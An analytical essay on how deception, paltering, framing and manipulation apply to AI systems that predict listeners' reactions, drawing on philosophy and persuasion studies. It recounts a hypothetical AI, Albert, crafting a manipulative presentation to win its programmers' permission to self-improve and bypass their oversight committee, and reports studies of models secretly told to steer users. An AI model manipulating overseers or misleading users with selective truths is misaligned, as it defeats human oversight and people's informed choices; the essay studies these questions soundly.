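# What "do not deceive" means for an AI system that models human minds in fine detail

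## What do lying, misleading, persuading and manipulating mean, and why does predicting the listener matter?

Deception, in the everyday sense, is getting someone to believe something false. Most people think it is usually wrong, and "do not deceive" is one of the first rules they would want an AI system to follow. The rule depends on distinctions that people draw without much thought, between lies, misleading truths and honest persuasion. People developed these distinctions for talking to each other, and a human speaker can predict only roughly how a listener will react. An AI system might predict this far more precisely. If it can tell how a particular person will react to each thing it could say, then choosing what to say starts to look like choosing that person's reaction.

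### The ordinary terms

Lying is the narrowest of these concepts. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. If Sophie has homework and tells Nicole that she got none today, she has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her. A lie can also happen to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to fool his interrogators, and the comrade turns out to be there. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) captures such cases by classifying statements according to whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true, which yields four kinds of speech act. The model leaves out speakers who have no belief either way, whom some philosophers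 would also call liars.

Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In Thomas Carson's example, a student who cheated tells the dean that he did not. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. On the traditional definition he has not lied, because he doesn't intend to deceive the dean. Carson and several others say that he has lied, because he vouched for something he believed to be false.

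Deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they end up with a false belief. It does not require words. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring so that people will think he is married deceives everyone who draws that conclusion. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as deceiving. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say she deceived him by accident. Many others hold that deception must be intentional and that Steffi merely misled him. Philosophers also disagree about whether omissions count, such as leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected, and whether keeping someone ignorant counts when no false belief results.

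The disagreement over whether deception requires intention extends to AI. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) draws on the philosophers to formally define deception for AI agents, and its definition requires intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops that requirement and counts as deception any behaviour that induces false beliefs to the system's benefit.

A speaker can also deceive while saying only what is true. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with Valentino last night. John infers that she hasn't seen him, because he assumes that she is answering his question. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature, and psychologists call what Mary did paltering. Some philosophers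 class paltering as lying. On the traditional definition, it is an attempt to deceive without lying, so Mary hasn't broken a rule against lying, though she has broken a rule against deception if John is misled. As restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Ward and colleagues' definition of deception also covers true statements and strategic omissions.

Persuasion here means any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the attempt is acceptable. A friend who shows you the timetable and convinces you to take the earlier train has persuaded you. So has a campaigner whose picture of a diseased lung makes you quit smoking, even though you learned nothing new from it.

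To call something manipulation is to criticize it, at least in ordinary speech. Manipulation is influence that works on a person's reasoning, feelings or choice in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the running example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans another, and who has run out of reasons to offer her. He can make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk. None of these tactics need involve a false belief, and Tonya may see what he is doing. Other tactics, like exaggerating the advantages of his plan, shade into deception. Philosophers have no agreed definition that covers all these tactics, and they disagree over whether manipulation works by bypassing a person's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. Whether a tactic is manipulation also depends on the circumstances. If Tonya is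 planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

### What a listener model does

A listener model predicts how a particular person's beliefs, feelings and choices will respond to what a speaker says. For each sentence the speaker might say, it predicts what the person would probably believe afterwards and choose as a result. Everyone has rough listener models of their friends and colleagues.

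Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, wrote a simple one down in mathematics. Their listener starts with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each possible state of the world $w$. On hearing an utterance $u$, the listener rules out every state in which $u$ would be false and rescales the rest:

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](w)\,P(w)$$

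Here $[\![u]\!](w)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $w$ and 0 otherwise. The listener then works out how much reward to expect from each available action $a$ under the new beliefs, and leans towards the actions that promise more:

$$R_L(a,u)=\sum_w R(a,w)\,P_L(w \mid u), \qquad \pi_L(a \mid u) \propto e^{\beta R_L(a,u)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strictly the listener follows the expected reward. The utterance influences the listener's beliefs, and those beliefs influence the listener's action. A speaker who knows how both steps work can work backwards from the outcome it wants to the sentence that produces it.

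The outcome a speaker aims for can greatly affect both how often it tells the truth and how well the listener chooses. Sumers and colleagues simulated three speakers, all well-meaning and fully informed. The first aimed to make the listener's beliefs accurate. The second picked the best action for the listener and tried to get the listener to take it. The third, the "combined" speaker, tried to give the listener beliefs that would lead to rewarding choices. The listener had to choose among three objects, each worth the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and the speaker could send one message about the value of one feature. Across all 84 possible sets of three objects, the belief-oriented speaker always told the truth, and the listener chose the best object half the time. The action-oriented speaker told the truth 33% of the time, and the listener chose the best object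 77% of the time. For the combined speaker, the figures were 36% and 74%.

So most of what the last two speakers said was false but helpful. They exaggerated, for instance by saying that circles were worth 2 when they were worth 1. When the listener applied that belief to other sets of objects, it did slightly worse than a listener who had heard the truth. The combined speaker became more truthful when it had to consider a larger range of choices. These are idealised agents in a toy game, and the figures don't show how often any real system misleads people. But all three speakers had the same listener model and the same goodwill, and the truthful one differed from the others in the quantity it was maximising.

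Human speakers make similar trade-offs. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a guide to the family of models that Sumers and colleagues extended, describes a speaker who is asked for an opinion on a friend's haircut and weighs informing the friend against pleasing them. In these models, a friend who knows that the speaker likes to be kind will discount a compliment, but this defence is only as good as the friend's understanding of the speaker.

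### The patient and the adviser

Suppose an AI adviser is talking to a patient who must decide whether to have an operation that nine in ten patients survive. Its listener model predicts an 82% chance that she will accept if the adviser says "90% survive", 56% if it says "10% die", and 70% if it gives both figures. These predictions are invented. The model also predicts her chance of accepting if the adviser says nothing, because she will still decide based on what she already believes.

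The sizes of the gaps are made up, but their direction is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear its survival rate than its fatality rate. The idealised listener of the equations above would show no gap, because "90% survive" and "10% die" are true in exactly the same states of the world and so lead to the same beliefs and the same choice. The difference between 82% and 56% comes from something in human minds that those equations leave out, and the adviser can predict it only because its model is detailed enough to include how this patient reacts to wording.

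A human doctor in the adviser's place, who has never seen these rates, might say "90% survive" because her teachers put it that way. The patient's chance of accepting would still be 82%, but she wouldn't know that another true sentence would have lowered it to 56%. The adviser knows the acceptance rate for each sentence, and over a hundred patients like this one, the choice between the two shorter wordings would change about 26 decisions. A doctor who has read the research on framing is somewhere in between, since she knows which way each wording pushes but not how far it pushes this patient. This suggests that the adviser differs from the doctor in degree, which makes it hard to say at what point knowing the effect of one's words becomes a problem.

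### "Cannot help but manipulate you"

*What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, presents the puzzle in its simplest form. The opening post, by Douglas_Reay, describes Albert, an AI under development that wants its programmers' permission to improve itself faster because it thinks a rival system is dangerous. Albert prepares an accurate, neutral slide presentation and predicts that the programmers will respond by referring the matter to their oversight committee. It then prepares another that echoes horror films they have seen and exploits their weak grasp of exponential growth, and predicts that this one will get their permission. Several participants wanted a flat ban on manipulating the programmers. One participant, whom another calls VAuroch, replied that even putting conclusions on slides instead of in plain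 text is manipulation if the AI foresees that the slides will get a different response. VAuroch wrote that, in general, someone who can reliably predict your actions from what they tell you "cannot help but manipulate you".

Applied to the patient, the argument is that the adviser must say something or stay silent, and it knows the acceptance rate that goes with each option. Whatever it does will therefore influence her in a way it knows in advance. If influencing someone in a way you know in advance is manipulation, the adviser manipulates her whatever it does and cannot follow a rule against manipulation.

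The earlier steps of the argument seem right, so it depends on its claim about what manipulation is, which is far from obvious. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions, start from the same fact and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because a doctor cannot avoid framing the figures somehow, deliberately choosing a frame is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway car and is bound to bump into other passengers. He uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The shove is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable. The example also counts against VAuroch's argument, because every passenger in the car can foresee bumping somebody, but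 only Jones is shoving.

The puzzle is confusing partly because it conflates three questions. One is whether the adviser influences the patient. It does, whichever of the three wordings it uses, and so does the doctor who talks from habit. If influence alone were manipulation, every doctor who explained a risk would be manipulating the patient.

Another question is whether the adviser aims at a result, which can't be settled from the sentence alone. Three advisers might each tell the patient "90% survive". The first searched for the wording with the highest acceptance rate. The second uses the hospital's standard phrase and never consults its predictions. The third chose the wording that best helps patients like her understand the risk. The patient hears the same words and has the same 82% chance of accepting in each case, but only the first adviser was trying to get her consent. The third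 also chose its wording by predicted reaction, though, and a participant in the LessWrong thread raised this difficulty. Someone had proposed suspending Albert as soon as it began optimising over its programmers' reactions. The participant replied that an AI that merely wants information from its programmers does that too, and asked how to tell the cases apart. It seems necessary to ask which result the system is aiming at, but some people doubt that the answer can be relied on much. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces the whole distinction between guiding people and manipulating them to incoherent intuitions about free will.

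Whether the patient ends up with a false belief is a separate question from what the adviser aimed at. An adviser that quotes an outdated survival figure in good faith gives her a false belief without aiming to. An adviser that gets her consent by making her feel she would be letting her family down has aimed at a result, perhaps without giving her any false belief. The adviser that searched for whatever would get the highest acceptance rate, and found a true sentence, is harder to classify. The patient's belief about the figure is correct, but she may also feel that the operation is safer than one death in ten would warrant. Whether that feeling is a false belief depends on how broadly we define belief.

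## How closely can AI systems model the people they talk to?

The adviser in the earlier example can predict exactly how likely its patient is to consent after each sentence it might use. In tests, real systems are far less precise about a single person, though they are somewhat better at predicting how people respond on average. They are already very persuasive, but little of that comes from knowing whom they are talking to.

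### Predicting answers and choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build one model that predicts human behaviour across many kinds of task. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on people's choices in psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts the choices of some participants in the test data well, and it did very well on a benchmark its makers devised for comparing such models. They took this as a sign that Centaur works somewhat as human minds do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that inference, since matching people's choices doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do. The dispute hardly matters for an AI system choosing its words, because a correct prediction is just as useful whatever produced it. A more important limitation is that choices in a laboratory task are very different from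 a patient's reaction to a sentence.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each, then had a language model use each interview to answer questions as that person would. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the simulations would have matched 68%.

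Human–AI Coevolution, in its entry on *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, lists scores of 83% for simulations built from interviews, 82% for those built from survey answers and 86% for those built from both, so a long conversation seems to have added little to a questionnaire. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the researchers wrote that current architectures "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

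Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the toughest test of such simulations. They objected that Park and colleagues had not released their data, and that well-known surveys may already be in a language model's training data. So they ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on people who had earlier answered over 500 questions about themselves. A language model predicted each person's new answers from all of their earlier ones. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the real answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between predicted and real answers across people, which shows how well the model predicts who will answer higher than whom.

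| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random guessing scores 0.63, and giving a model hundreds of a person's own answers raised the score by only 0.002 over giving it demographics such as age, sex and income, a difference that could be chance. The correlation did improve, but it stayed low. Peng and colleagues explain the difference between the two measures with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person. An adviser with this kind of information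 might be able to predict which of two patients is more swayed by wording, but not how likely either is to accept.

Predictions for groups were better but not very good. The average predicted answer missed the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error you would expect from asking ten people. The simulations also showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but failed to show it in a new one. The same could happen with the patient, because describing a risk as a survival rate or a death rate is a textbook example of framing. A model could predict her reaction to "90% survive" because its training data included the research, yet be unable to predict her reaction to a sentence that nobody has studied. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't solve the problem, and the best correlation from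 any set-up was 0.23.

### Predicting the effect of words

Predicting how someone will react to what you say is a different task from answering a survey as they would. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the researchers had secretly told GPT-4o to steer the person, either helpfully or harmfully. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the person's starting belief, and predicted the final rating.

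The predicted and actual changes had correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions were somewhat informative. But even the best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14 points on average. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting "no change" every time would have given an average error of about 16, and the other three models did no better than that or only slightly better. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores helped one model and made little difference to the rest. The models could also read the person's replies, which made their task easier than that of a speaker like the adviser, which must predict the reaction before it speaks.

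Shen and colleagues also ran existing tools for detecting manipulation and deception over the conversations. The tools' flags had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to the size of the change, and only weakly.

Another approach is to have a language model play the listener. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message in a debate with GPT-5, and compared the results with simulated listeners. About half the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then partly reverted, so an average would describe neither group. Ordinary language models simulated listeners poorly. Their simulated beliefs changed more when the persuader just repeated "This proposition is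 true" than when GPT-5 argued the case, so an adviser that tested its messages on them would learn to repeat claims instead of arguing for them. In one debate about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while real arguments moved it by less than 0.01.

The researchers got more human-like behaviour from a listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, which each argument nudges up or down. But its average error in reproducing the belief changes of specific people was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary models and 0.151 for simply using the result of another person with similar starting beliefs. This was a pilot on a single proposition, and the gaps are too small to rank the methods. There is little sign yet that the network models specific individuals better, though it may well be a better model of people in general. Larooij and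 Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, see this kind of check against reality as the main unsolved problem for simulations built on language models.

Predicting a reaction should be easier for a system that can work out what its listener believes and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Most tests of this ability are fixed lists of questions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an interactive test, in which a persuader chose which facts to reveal to get a target to pick a particular one of three policy proposals. The right facts depended on what the target already knew and cared about. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it was given that information but did no better than chance when it had to get it by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

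The target in that experiment was a bot. In two further experiments with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically clear only when it had the information about the target. The study tested only one model, and later models may be better at asking questions. But it shows that a system can be good at persuading people even if it is bad at finding out what they think.

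### Personal knowledge against volume of claims

If AI persuasiveness came mainly from modelling individuals in fine detail, giving a system personal information should make it much more persuasive. An early experiment suggested that it does. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 82% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher than in human debates, a difference that could easily be chance. The 82% figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%, so the experiment leaves open how much of the effect came from personalisation. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), personalised debate was less persuasive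 than a simple version, and a mixture of personalisation and statistics worked best.

A far larger study found that personalisation had only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. They tested three ways of using personal information. One put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it into the model's instructions, and the other two trained models on that information and facts such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could, about five times the average effect of personalisation.

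Responding to the listener can help persuade them, even though the figure for personalisation is small. That figure measures the effect of extra information about the person. Every model in the study could already read and answer what the person wrote, and conversation was over 40% more persuasive than a fixed message.

One part of the study closely resembles the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on over 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's belief. At each turn the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The trained predictor is a crude listener model in the sense used here. Choosing replies this way made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. For commercial models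 the gain was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

More recent work suggests that AI systems persuade partly through the volume of what they write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. But an AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and moved opinions by the same amount as debaters who had received extra coaching.

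The main experiments had no separate condition for personalisation, so they can't measure its effect. If the AI had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it would probably have kept some of its lead under the length limit, but it kept none. The AI may not have used what it could infer about them, because it was instructed to supply information.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise, but it would be little comfort to a patient who had already had the operation.

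### What happened to accuracy

The methods that made the AI systems in the 2025 study more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on belief lowered accuracy by about two points in the open models. The researchers estimated that 30% of claims were inaccurate for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, compared with 16% on average.

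The evidence suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found that more inaccurate claims didn't go with more persuasion. Inaccuracy and persuasion more likely occurred together because a system pushed to make many claims runs short of good ones. The inaccuracy is also avoidable, since training a model on successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive.

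In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An inaccurate claim isn't necessarily a lie, and the experiments didn't establish whether the models could have detected the errors. But the pattern resembles the simulation by Sumers and colleagues, in which well-meaning speakers drifted from the truth once they aimed at something other than accurate beliefs. Selecting replies for their effect on opinion doesn't favor true ones if false ones work as well.

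### How much of the puzzle applies now

The adviser could realistically predict how each wording affects patients on average, but not how it would affect this patient. A hospital could learn the averages without any AI by trying both wordings on enough people, and a system that talks to thousands of patients could learn them from its own records. Once it has them, its choice of wording changes how many patients accept, even if it can't identify which ones it affected. Its aim therefore matters, and it is hard to call either wording neutral. Researchers have already built systems that select replies by their predicted effect on belief.

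VAuroch's argument in the LessWrong discussion requires reliable predictions about an individual, and a model that barely beats a guess of "no change" doesn't provide them. Present systems also may not know which true sentence would leave this particular patient with a false impression, so that part of the puzzle assumes more capable systems, or at least better-informed ones.

It is hard to judge how far off they are, because many of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and a questionnaire is a poor substitute for experience of how someone reacts. An assistant that had talked to the same person every day for a year would have a record of her responses to thousands of sentences, which is much closer to what the adviser would need. None of these experiments gave a system a record like that.

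## Can true statements deceive, and is any wording neutral?

An adviser with a detailed record of someone's reactions would rarely need to lie to deceive them. Suppose a patient asks whether her surgeon has much experience with an operation, and the adviser replies, "She has been a surgeon for twenty years." That is true, but the surgeon has performed this operation only twice. The patient will probably believe that the surgeon has done it many times.

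### How a true sentence causes a false belief

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how this works in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". He held that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by saying enough for the purpose at hand, saying only what they have reason to believe, keeping to the point and being clear. The patient relies on these expectations to infer more than the adviser said. Its answer doesn't literally address her question, but she assumes that it is cooperating and so must consider the surgeon's twenty years of experience relevant. That experience would be relevant only if it included plenty of operations like hers, so she concludes that it did.

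This conclusion is an implicature. The adviser could have cancelled it without contradicting itself by adding "but she has done this operation only twice", which is why Grice didn't count implicatures as part of what a sentence literally says. The patient's reasoning was sound, and it would have led her to the truth if the speaker had been cooperative. Conversation would be very difficult without such inferences.

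Speakers who exploit these inferences are paltering. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) asked 184 executives on a negotiation course how often they did this. About half (52%) said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright in at least some. Nearly a third considered their palters honest, but only 5% considered their lies honest.

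This survey deserves less weight than the paper's experiments. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, three of her four co-authors reported that she helped collect data for the survey of executives but not for the other studies. The fourth didn't know.

In one of the experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could tell the truth or lie and say it never had. Others could tell the truth or palter, by saying how smoothly the car drove and how well it had started in the cold last week. The truth gave them a 30% chance of winning a dollar, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Although paltering was less likely to win the dollar than lying,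 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

Rogers and colleagues then tested how well palters work face to face. Eighty students played the seller of a piece of land that was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, who was secretly working with the researchers, planned commercial development. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer admitted this, denied it, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

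| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, worked about as well as lying, and the differences could all be due to chance. Before the truth came out, sellers trusted the paltering buyer as much as the honest one. Afterwards, they rated the palterer about as dishonest as the liar. In further studies, people who paltered judged their behaviour more kindly than the people they misled did, and observers judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. An AI system that avoided false statements but gained from people's false beliefs would have the same opportunity to palter as these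 buyers.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in 2012 that misleading someone with the truth is, with some exceptions, no better than lying to them, though many people think it is. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday, when he was well, but knows that he has since been killed. Out of kindness, the doctor might lie and say "He is well", or say truthfully "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy". Saul saw no moral gain in choosing the true sentence, since either way the woman would believe the same falsehood and the doctor would have the same motive.

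One common defence of the ordinary view is that the listener shares the responsibility because she drew the false conclusion herself. This defence weakens as the speaker gets better at predicting her. If the adviser knows that this patient will almost certainly take "twenty years" to mean plenty of practice, it leaves very little to her judgement, less than a speaker who merely hopes she will jump to that conclusion.

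The philosopher Jonathan Webber replied to Saul that a lie damages trust in both what a speaker says and what they imply, whereas a palter damages only trust in what they imply. If you know that someone palters but never lies, you can still rely on their literal words. This argument holds up better when the speaker has a model of the listener. The patient can ask "How many times has she done this operation?", and an adviser that never lies must either give the number or visibly avoid the question. But the patient has to know which question to ask and notice when it hasn't been answered. The sellers in the land experiment did ask the right question, and nearly all of them accepted the palter as an answer.

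Clea Rees, another of Saul's critics, argued that misleading is usually worse than lying because it exploits more of the listener's trust. Someone who misleads you with a true sentence needs you to interpret it charitably as well as believe it, whereas a liar needs only your belief. Nobody has settled this dispute, but both Saul and Rees would deny that an adviser has done well enough if every sentence it says is true.

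### What a choice of wording gives away

The choice between "90% survive" and "10% die" seems different from paltering, because neither sentence leaves out a fact that the other contains. People still react to them differently. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Despite their medical training, the physicians, like the other two groups, found surgery much more attractive when the researchers described outcomes as chances of living instead of chances of dying.

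*Puzzle*, a teaching page from Statistics.com, gives an example in which 84% of surgeons chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive the first month, and 50% chose it when told that 10% die in that month. The page cites no study, so the size of the effect is much less well established than its direction.

McNeil and colleagues found that people also chose surgery more often when the two treatments were named, and when outcomes were given as life expectancies instead of probabilities. Anyone trying to describe this choice honestly must make all of these decisions, and each one affects what people choose.

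Psychologists have usually treated such reactions as irrational because the two sentences are logically equivalent (each must be true if the other is), so a consistent person should respond to both in the same way. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that this is the wrong standard. A patient learns the survival rate from a particular speaker, who chose to say "90% survive" and could have put it another way. If speakers are more likely to choose those words when they think well of an operation, then the words are evidence that this speaker does.

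The argument needs only Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Let $C$ be some fact that matters to the listener's choice, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two wordings. If the speaker must use one of them, then

$$P(\text{says } A \mid C) > P(\text{says } A \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid \text{says } A) > P(C \mid \text{says } B)$$

Suppose a doctor can describe an operation's odds as "90% survive" or "10% die." In this invented example, doctors who think the odds are good for an operation of its kind say "90% survive" 80% of the time, and other doctors say it half the time. A patient starts with a credence of 0.5 that her doctor thinks the odds are good. She should raise it to about 0.62 on hearing "90% survive" and lower it to about 0.29 on hearing "10% die." If she stayed at 0.5 in both cases, she would be ignoring evidence.

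Sher and McKenzie therefore call two wordings information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from which one the speaker chooses. They report strong evidence that descriptions of a single proportion, like a survival rate, fail this test in ordinary speech. They are less sure about choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, where it is less clear what a listener could infer from the speaker's wording. In the best-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone, but most prefer the gamble when they are told instead that 400 people will die under the same programme.

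*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines statements like "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which assert equality but make boys the standard of comparison. Across two experiments, 1,593 people read a short report containing such sentences, with either girls or boys as the standard, and then said which group was naturally better at math. They were also tested on how well they could infer a writer's beliefs from this kind of wording. Those who were better at this were more likely to favour the group the report had used as the standard. This supports the view that some framing effects come from understanding a speaker well, though a correlation can't prove it.

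But people can reject what they infer. In the first experiment, Holmes and colleagues asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who didn't mention the comparison, 77% said boys were better when boys were the standard, compared with 35% when girls were the standard. Among those who did mention it, the figures were 51% and 29%. When the researchers replaced girls and boys with groups that have no such stereotype, noticing the comparison no longer weakened the effect. People seem to have resisted the implication when they had a reason to object to it and accepted it otherwise.

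If wording carries information in this way, "it's the same fact either way" is a poor defence of the adviser's choice of wording. In *Meaning and framing*, Fisher considers whether the extra information could be part of what the sentences mean rather than an implicature. If so, "90% survive" and "10% die" wouldn't mean quite the same thing.

### Does having to choose a wording excuse the choice?

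The defenders of nudges mentioned earlier think it does, because a doctor has to frame the figures somehow. Giving both figures doesn't avoid the problem, because one has to come first. Likewise, a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Even accurate information can steer people by drawing attention to its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste.

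Jones's shove on the crowded subway is a good reply to the claim that framing is innocent just because it is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones harmed his rival for his own benefit, whereas a doctor who says "90% survive" because patients understand that wording better has done nothing comparable.

Probably no wording is neutral, if neutral means having no effect on the patient's choice. The adviser predicts acceptance rates of 82%, 56% and 70% for its three options, but 70% isn't the correct rate just because it lies in the middle. Every patient hears the choice described in some wording, so there is no unaffected choice to use as the standard.

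Sher and McKenzie's work suggests a more modest kind of neutrality, in which a wording is neutral in what it reveals about the speaker. If a hospital requires every doctor to say "90% survive, 10% die" in that order about every operation with those odds, a patient who knows the rule has no reason to read a recommendation into the phrase, though it might still make her feel better or worse. She couldn't check for this kind of neutrality by examining the sentence alone, because it depends on the rule and on her knowing it.

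### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have studied how much a speaker can achieve through choices of this kind when the listener does know the rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a speaker can sway a perfectly rational listener who knows the speaker is trying to. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

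The prosecutor can choose which investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test that always flags the guilty and also flags 3 in 7 of the innocent, even though the judge knows exactly how the test works.

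Out of 1,000 defendants, the test flags all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. The judge's credence after a flag is therefore

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

This is just enough for her to convict. When the test doesn't flag someone, her credence falls to 0 and she acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

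The prosecutor hasn't pushed her beliefs upwards overall. Her credence is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, so on average it is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$$

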